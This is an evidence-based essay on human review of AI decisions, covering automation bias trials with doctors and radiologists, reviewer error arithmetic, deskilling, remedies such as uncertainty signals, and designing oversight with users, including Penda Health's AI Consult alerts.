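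At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but designers and managers had decided what they would see, what they would practise and when the machine would hand over control.

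The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* contrasts actual practice, where control is spread over many people but responsibility is still thought of as belonging to one, with the usual assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine. The benefits clerk is in this position. If the office wrongly stops a family's payments, the file will name her but won't mention the penalties for overruling the model.

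One reply is that individual responsibility makes people careful, and that holding nobody responsible would be worse. This is persuasive for the lawyer, who could have left out the citation, but much less so for the clerk. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' principle that responsibility should match ability and authority distinguishes the two cases well.

Data protection law mainly holds the organisation responsible. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined Uber rather than an employee. Arnold & Porter stresses that an organisation that buys an AI tool remains responsible for the decisions it makes with the tool, whoever built it. Medical councils and bar regulators, however, discipline individuals. A doctor may therefore lose her licence while the hospital that set six seconds per renewal escapes attention.

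Records can also protect reviewers. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that accountability becomes clearer when people can prove that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. A log showing only the clerk's click would make her position worse, but it would help her a great deal if it also showed that she had 90 seconds and no access to the hospital letter. The office should therefore record the conditions of the review as well as its result.

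### Letting the system act alone

If human review achieves nothing, an organisation can improve it or, for many decisions under UK law, drop it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells employers that they must either ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or treat the decision as automated and provide the required safeguards.

An office has good reason to drop a review that adds nothing. Suppose the benefits model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Clerks who spend three minutes on each file correct 4 of the mistakes but wrongly overrule 6 correct decisions, so 22 mistakes remain after 50 hours of work. The office could instead let the model decide and spend the same 50 hours giving half an hour each to 100 people who contest the result. These reviewers would often have information the clerks lacked, because the claimant can tell them about the hospital stay.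 If half of the 20 people with wrong decisions appealed and the reviewers corrected all 10 cases, 10 mistakes would remain.

The office would also be more honest if it dropped the review. A token reviewer lets the office say a human decided, which may deprive the claimant of the rights that come with an automated decision. Once the office admits that the system decides alone, the claimant is entitled to an explanation and to have a human look at her case, and managers can no longer blame the reviewer.

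Appeals depend on people knowing that they can object. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. People who are ill or cannot read the letter well are especially likely to miss the chance to object. An appeal also comes too late for some harms, such as a death after a wrong renewal or an eviction while payments were stopped.

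Before an office removes human reviewers, it should measure how much they improve its decisions. It should automate first where mistakes are easy to reverse and easy for the affected person to notice. A system could also approve straightforward claims on its own but send every proposed refusal to an official. Wrongly approved claims would still cost public money, but no one would lose a payment without a human decision. If mistakes are irreversible and reviewers cannot catch them, the office should not use the system for that decision unless its error rate without review is acceptable.

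## How well human reviewers catch errors

Whether an office should keep its reviewers depends on how many of the AI's mistakes they correct and how many new ones they make. Suppose an AI gets 3% of cases wrong, and a reviewer who reads every case changes 1% of the right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases if she corrects 60% of the AI's errors and if she corrects 20%.

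| Per 1,000 cases | No review | Corrects 60% | Corrects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Right answers she spoils | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Final errors | 30 (3%) | 21.7 (2.17%) | 33.7 (3.37%) |

Like the clerks in the earlier benefits example, the weaker reviewer adds more errors than she removes. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and s the share of right answers she spoils, the general formula is:

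final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

In this example, she has to correct about a third of the errors to avoid adding more than she removes. That gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could make wrong. If the AI were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, a reviewer who changed 1% of right answers to wrong ones would add more errors than she removed, even if she corrected all of the AI's.

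The formula counts all errors equally. Suppose 3 of the AI's 30 errors could kill someone. If the weaker reviewer's 6 corrections include those 3, and the answers she spoils cause people no more trouble than a phone call, she does far more good than harm. The formula also leaves out the time review takes and the chance that a reviewer notices a pattern of errors that the supplier can fix for every later case. It treats c and s as fixed, although both probably change with the workload, the kind of error and how often the AI is wrong.

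### Why people miss a machine's errors

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factory and aircraft controls, that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator. They then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear how the operator can tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. The operator also has to take over after long periods without practice, when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest.

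Rare errors make checking harder. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a source of information where little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer who reads 20 cases an hour from an AI that is wrong 3% of the time will come across an error about once every 100 minutes. Reading a file is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly, but the problem is similar.

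Automation bias also gets worse when people are busy. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed the bias to how people divide their attention and found that they skip their own checks most under a heavy mental load. Reviewers can therefore perform poorly when they are overloaded as well as when they have little to do.

A third cause is anchoring, in which the first opinion a person hears pulls her later judgement towards it. A doctor who reads "probably migraine" before she opens the notes may look mainly for signs of migraine. Language models might strengthen this effect because their writing sounds confident whether or not it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

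The same review calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
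|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong so often. The figures therefore show how strongly a suggestion can influence a specialist, not how often this happens at work.

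### Doctors who get wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Its 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

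Doctors given error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, if the flawed advice did not affect the others. The loss may have been larger among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice lowered scores even though the doctors had taken a course on AI's weaknesses. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

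In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations that doctors can check are a better safeguard. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from a system called CORA with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

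The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Among these, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and physicians who already partly believed CORA may have read its sources less critically. But the result resembles *Farris*, where the brief misdescribed real cases. A real source can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who checks it quickly.

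Wrong advice sometimes does less damage. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with help from an image-reading AI, which is not a language model. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, because they might have got some of those observations wrong without the AI too. Still, pathologists can check the AI's output against the tissue itself, while a doctor reading a written case has only the same text as the AI.

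### Does the AI do better alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of earlier research. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

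The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. Their example is a study that used the same design for several tasks, two of which appear in the first rows of the table below.

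| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial (median scores) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, 2026 trial | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Dermatology questions, 2026 | 71% | 83% | About 88% |

The third row comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model, and the two-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The doctors seemed to gain almost nothing from a tool that scored far higher than they did.

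Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve on this with the same cases and 70 American clinicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then compare the two analyses and criticise both. Clinicians gained 7 to 10 points from using the AI. They still scored no higher than the AI alone, although the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

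Chanda and colleagues' counts are detailed enough to apply the review formula to real doctors. The counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, so c was about 34%. They ended with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right, so s was about 10%. Their overall error rate was 17.4%, compared with 12.5% if they had always accepted CORA's answer. Most of the loss came from doctors who started with a wrong answer and kept it, rather than from doctors who trusted CORA too much.

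The trials support removing the doctor only from work that resembles the test. Everett and colleagues stress that a written case already contains the history, the examination and the test results, while a real clinician has to decide what to ask and what to test. Language models may also have an advantage on such cases because they were trained on many similar texts. In one conversation, a clinician corrected GPT-4's report of a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C).

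The tests are also far too small to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes. Everett and colleagues scored 30 of the AI's answers, all to the same six cases. Even if the answers had been to 30 different cases and none had contained a dangerous mistake, the failure rate could still be nearly 10% by the rule of three. The AI in this trial was old by 2026 standards, though, and a stronger model would probably widen its lead on written cases.

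These figures therefore make it hard to justify keeping a reviewer who has the same information as the AI but less expertise. The case for keeping a reviewer is much stronger when she has information the AI lacks, for example because she can examine the patient or phone the claimant.

### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Lawmakers also expect human overseers to stop a system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these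 people, and earned more if they chose well.

One group decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. A third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Both AIs were simple statistical models rather than language models. The researchers told participants what each system took into account, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

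The warning did not help much. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because both Germans and Italians preferred applicants from their own country and this still affected their choices.

Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it cost the participants money, since most of them would have earned more by following either system. An office that measured its oversight by counting overrides would have counted many, yet the discrimination still affected the participants' choices. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment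 with a similar result, in which participants' choices of whom to interview reflected the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations.

Thirteen of the European professionals gave follow-up interviews. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. The experiment was artificial, because real employers don't hire people to add up numbers for five minutes. But the pressure to put the employer first is probably stronger in a real job.

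### The missing trials with lawyers

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of the Pakistani trial with practising lawyers, giving them research with planted errors and counting how many they catch. This is a serious gap because courts rely more on lawyers' checking than hospitals do on doctors' checking.

The nearest evidence comes from a randomised trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the trial. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise an unfamiliar area of law from five sources, and half worked without it. All the students then worked without AI to answer questions and write a memo applying the law to new facts. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise the memo with Gemini.

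The students who had used AI at the start wrote better summaries in less time, and they also did better on the later memo, which they wrote without it. The final revision made the memo slightly worse in many cases. According to TaxProf Blog, AI tended to improve weak drafts and worsen first-rate ones. Under time pressure, students with good drafts had apparently accepted changes they should have rejected.

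Other legal trials measure different things. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports a trial of newer tools with 127 students. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Training in its use made judges more likely to adopt the assistant. A court system that can organise a trial of this size could also measure how many false citations its judges notice.

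### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes only if they still know how to do the work. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they do not use, and that the first generation to supervise an automated plant relies on experience from doing the job by hand, which later generations will not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

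The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The AI marked possible growths on the video during the examination, and was not a language model. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

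That is a large drop, about a fifth of the original rate. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it. The skill is also mainly visual, and the ability to read a legal brief or a patient's history may fade at a different rate.

People have worried about the effects of relying on language models much more than they have measured them. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings about premature acceptance of a model's output come largely from opinion papers and surveys. The Minnesota trial's results suggest the opposite, but it tested one use of AI on one problem, and its authors warn that skills may still decline over years. The danger seems greatest for trainees, who may never learn to do the work alone. A hospital could check for skill loss by having staff handle some cases without AI each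 month and comparing their results over time, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explaining the AI's reasoning to reviewers is the most popular way to help them catch errors, but one of the least reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to a review of 45 studies, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

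Asking the reviewer to decide before she sees the AI's answer should reduce anchoring. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference in overall scores, though clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial wasn't a fair test of judging first, because GPT-4 was usually right and its influence generally helped. In Chanda and colleagues' study, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, and many still abandoned correct answers afterwards. Judging first at least leaves a record of what the reviewer thought, so the organisation can see whether she is adding anything.

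Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer works only if the AI does not see theirs. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who went first pasted their views into the AI. Its supposedly independent list then included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when the AI went first, so the clinicians were partly getting their own opinions back.

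**Showing uncertainty.** Warnings on doubtful answers could direct reviewers' attention to where it is needed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

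This is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, but the use of planted errors may have made the remedy look more effective than it is. A second model can easily spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one and show a green light.

Relying on the model's own stated confidence to decide which answers to check seems riskier. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. The rate of high-confidence errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10, so a lawyer who checked only its low-confidence answers would have missed many mistakes.

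**Sending only doubtful cases.** Suppose the AI in the earlier example, which makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, can pick out 200 doubtful cases that contain 20 of the errors. The better reviewer corrects 12 of those errors and spoils about 2 right answers, leaving roughly 20 errors overall. That is slightly fewer than the 21.7 she would leave by reading everything, with a fifth of the work. She also meets an error in every 10 cases instead of every 33. If the AI picked the 200 cases no better than chance, about 28 errors would remain.

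Dividing the work between people and AI looks attractive in this calculation, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. Only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. Nobody reviews the other 800 cases, so under the UK's draft guidance those decisions would be solely automated. An organisation would need to review a random sample of them to find the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

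None of these trials tested a cap on the number of cases per reviewer. The argument for one is indirect. People skip checks when they are overloaded, and the Minnesota students made their memos worse in a rushed revision. The medical trials also gave doctors far more time than many real reviewers get. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent ten to twelve minutes on each case, and 8% of the time their diagnosis and next steps still got worse after they consulted the AI. A benefits clerk with 90 seconds per file will probably do worse than the doctors in any of these studies.

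An organisation could plant known errors in a reviewer's queue to keep her alert and to measure how many she catches. There seem to be no trials of this with language models. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. A reviewer who distrusts the model may also change more right answers to wrong ones. Telling reviewers in advance that a small number of cases are tests, and how many, might reduce that problem. The organisation would also need to ensure that planted cases could not be sent to a real patient or claimant.

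Planting errors is the easiest way to measure c, even if it doesn't make reviewers more alert. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate for errors like those is probably between 46% and 74%. Planting correct answers that look odd would measure s in the same way. Reviewers would also get the feedback that the European professionals asked for and that EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends. After a month of such tests, the office would know which column of the first table it is in.

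## Designing oversight with the people who use it

An office can plant errors in a reviewer's queue to measure how many she catches. If she catches few, the cause may be the length of the queue, the wording of the alerts or the form she has to fill in to overrule the model. Usually, other people decided all of these before she started. According to the sociotechnical argument, she and the people whose cases she reviews should have had a part in these decisions.

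The word "sociotechnical" goes back to a British coal mine. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief by Chen and Metcalf for the research institute Data & Society, describes a mine owner who brought in large cutting machines soon after the Second World War. The machines should have greatly raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were wiping out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute watched and interviewed the miners, and found that they had worked in small, stable teams, each paid by the weight of its own coal. The machines worked and the miners knew their trade, but the machines had broken up these teams and so did not fit the way the miners worked.

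### The argument

Applied to a language model in a clinic or an advice office, the argument runs as follows.

1. Harm arises from the whole working system, which includes the model, its users, their organisation and its rules.
2. The people who use the system, and the people it affects, know things about it that its developers do not.
3. Deciding which errors to tolerate and what counts as fair is a choice between values, so it needs a process that the people affected can regard as legitimate.
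4. Therefore these people should help design the oversight.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues for looking at the whole system. It describes five "abstraction traps", mistakes that engineers make when they leave the social setting out of a problem. The examples below apply these traps to a triage chatbot.

| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Studying the model without the people around it | Testing whether the chatbot flags emergencies, but not whether a nurse responds |
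| Portability | Assuming that a tool made for one place suits another | Moving the chatbot from a city hospital to a clinic two hours from an ambulance |
| Formalism | Expecting a formula to capture a contested idea such as fairness | Equalising miss rates but giving patients no way to object |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the organisation | Receptionists stop asking callers questions because the chatbot does |
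| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technology | Buying a chatbot when the telephone line needs two more nurses |

The reasoning about values draws heavily on *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), which argues that people need to agree on what safety means for each AI system, and that mathematics alone cannot settle this. The paper takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea of a hard choice, in which the options matter about equally but differ in kind, so no common scale ranks them. It argues that developers should not make such choices on other people's behalf, and that those people should have channels for shaping the criteria. It treats dissent as useful feedback, because an unforeseen objection may mean that the definition of safety needs changing.

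The case for designing oversight with its users is less direct than its supporters tend to suggest. A developer that accepts that harm arises from the whole system could respond by testing the product on real users without giving them any say. It could also interview them for their knowledge and then decide alone. Only the claim about values gives people a reason to share in the decision, and it applies to patients and claimants at least as strongly as to staff.

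### What happened when the public used the models

The best test of whether performance depends on the model alone or on the whole system is a randomised trial from Oxford that Bean and colleagues published in February 2026, separate from the review of benchmarks described earlier. The researchers wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions and asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any other method they liked, mostly a search engine. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

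| | Named the right condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | 44% |

In the trial, people without a chatbot named the right condition more than 40% of the time, so the chatbots seem to have made their users slightly worse at identifying conditions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the trial as a reason not to let language models triage patients on their own.

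Accuracy fell at two stages. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that people gave the models incomplete information, and that the models still named the right condition in 65–73% of cases, 22 to 30 percentage points below their results with the full scenario. Accuracy fell by at least another 30 points between the chatbot's reply and the person's final answer. A reply can list several possible conditions, and a user who can't tell which one fits may pick the wrong one.

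Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to get help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

The participants were acting out written scenarios, and a person who is really in pain might give more detail or less. The trial still strongly supports the claim that good answers from a model do not guarantee good results from the people using it. It supports involving users in design less strongly, because the person with the "terrible headache" did not know that the missing word "suddenly" mattered and could not have told a developer to ask about it. The developer could learn this by watching people use the chatbot,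 without giving them a formal role in design.

### Would newer models do better?

The Oxford trial tested three models from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models and real users, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The closest studies use scripts or simulated patients.

In July 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" from someone who turns out to have signs of a blood clot. Each model handled each case once, making 12 conversations. In 9 of the 12, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, none of the first replies gave home-care advice. The instruction also led the models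 to write a summary for a clinician in 10 of the 12 conversations, up from none.

The instruction did not fix everything. In the case of a vomiting patient who had skipped insulin, only one of the three models given it asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply. Much of a diagnosis depends on the questions a clinician asks. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

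Tests of models alone are not enough either, because they can make a chatbot look worse or better than it is. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. The best version was right 74% of the time, and newer versions were not better overall. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five 2026 models triaged better when given messages like those patients write than when given exam-style prompts.

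### Alerts that clinicians helped to shape

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o reads the officer's notes during the visit and points out possible mistakes.

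In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in a sample of 100 cases, yet officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version ran in the background. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the officer had to acknowledge before going on. Penda arrived at changes like these by testing the tool with officers, asking for their comments and watching them work.

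| Problem in use | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice arrived when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the officer had explained the plan | The model commented as soon as the officer finished each part of the record |
| Red alerts about missing medical history were too frequent | A looser threshold for history, while missing vital signs still turned the alert red |
| Officers waited in case an alert was on its way | A green tick |
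| The model asked for tests that the clinics did not offer | Instructions rewritten for local practice |
| Replies slowed down when many officers were working | New code that brought the average below three seconds |

A developer in California would have struggled to guess most of these problems. The timing problem shows this best, because even perfect advice can come too late. An officer who has just told a mother which medicine her child needs does not want to call her back and contradict himself.

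Good design was not enough to make officers act on the alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among officers for whom the tool ran without showing its output. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, told each officer how they ranked against the others and praised those who did well. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. Officers also learned from the tool. The share of visits in which its first comment was red fell from 45% to 35%.

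### The effect on errors and on patients

Penda randomly assigned half the officers in each of 15 clinics to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits, although the two groups, as reported, add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
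| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The last row implies that raters saw a meaningful treatment error in about 49% of visits with AI, down from about 57% without it. In the first month, before coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

These results call for caution. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the drop in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Visits in the AI group took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the physicians, and took part in the analysis and the writing. The raters did not know which group a visit belonged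 to, which limits how far OpenAI's interest could have affected the ratings, but it could still have affected how the researchers analysed and presented them.

Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered.

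Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a more independent trial from April to July 2025, funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the results for 103 randomised officers and 9,347 patients. Experts again rated the notes and treatment plans more highly when officers had AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

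The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious. One of them, Bilal Mateen, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The article also describes the kind of case that a trial's averages can hide. A yellow alert prompted an officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

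Both studies compared AI Consult with no AI, and neither compared it with a version that engineers had designed without the officers. This is their main limit as evidence for the sociotechnical argument. Penda's experience makes it very plausible that the officers' part in the design improved the tool, but better software, coaching and pressure from managers all arrived within a few months, and the results cannot separate their effects.

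### Monitoring software that did not fit the work

American home care went much worse. In 2016 Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and makes them log their activities. Lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud and waste, and told states to keep the burden minimal. According to Chen and Metcalf, the app made care worse. Much of an aide's work does not divide into tasks she can tick off, and aides felt burdened, watched and in some cases treated as criminals.

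The app was not a language model, and it was built to monitor workers rather than help them, so comparing it with Penda is not a fair test. The case still shows the limits of asking users only about screens and buttons. Aides asked about those might have suggested a simpler log, but Chen and Metcalf ask the larger question of whether a surveillance app was an appropriate response to the problems of American home care at all. People can influence that decision only if somebody asks them before the purchase.

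Staff can sometimes make a tool work even when designers built it without them. The designers of Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, had planned around doctors' expertise. But nurses and technicians ended up doing most of the work of dealing with the system and interpreting its output. It succeeded only because they took on work that nobody had planned for, finding new ways to communicate with doctors and repairing routines that the system had disrupted.

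### Working through one tool

A housing advice charity might want a language model to read tenants' messages, pick out urgent ones for a same-day call, and write a summary for the adviser. Before buying anything, the charity could set up a group of two advisers, a receptionist, three former clients and a manager, pay the former clients for their time, and give the group authority over the tool's settings.

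The group starts by mapping the work, following 20 old cases from the first message to the outcome. The receptionist says many tenants send a photograph of a court letter and never type the date. A former client says she used to ignore calls from withheld numbers because debt collectors used them, so she would have missed a call from the charity. A supplier could not discover either problem from the model's score on a legal exam.

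Next they agree which errors matter most. The advisers put a missed eviction date first. The former clients are more worried about a reassuring automatic reply, because a tenant who believes there is no hurry may stop looking for help. The group decides that the tool must ask whether the tenant has received a letter with a date on it before it gives any advice. Hua and colleagues' instruction likewise led medical chatbots to ask questions before giving advice.

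To choose a threshold, the charity runs the tool on 1,000 old messages, 50 of them urgent. It has enough advisers to make 150 same-day calls for every 1,000 messages.

| Setting | Urgent messages flagged | False alarms | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 of 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Middle | 47 of 50 | 103 | 150 |
| Broad | 49 of 50 | 301 | 350 |

The broad setting finds the most urgent cases, and a supplier would probably advertise it. But the advisers could call only 150 of the 350 people it flags. If they called people in no particular order, they would reach about 21 of the urgent tenants that day, compared with 47 on the middle setting. The right threshold depends on the number of advisers, so it should change when an adviser leaves.

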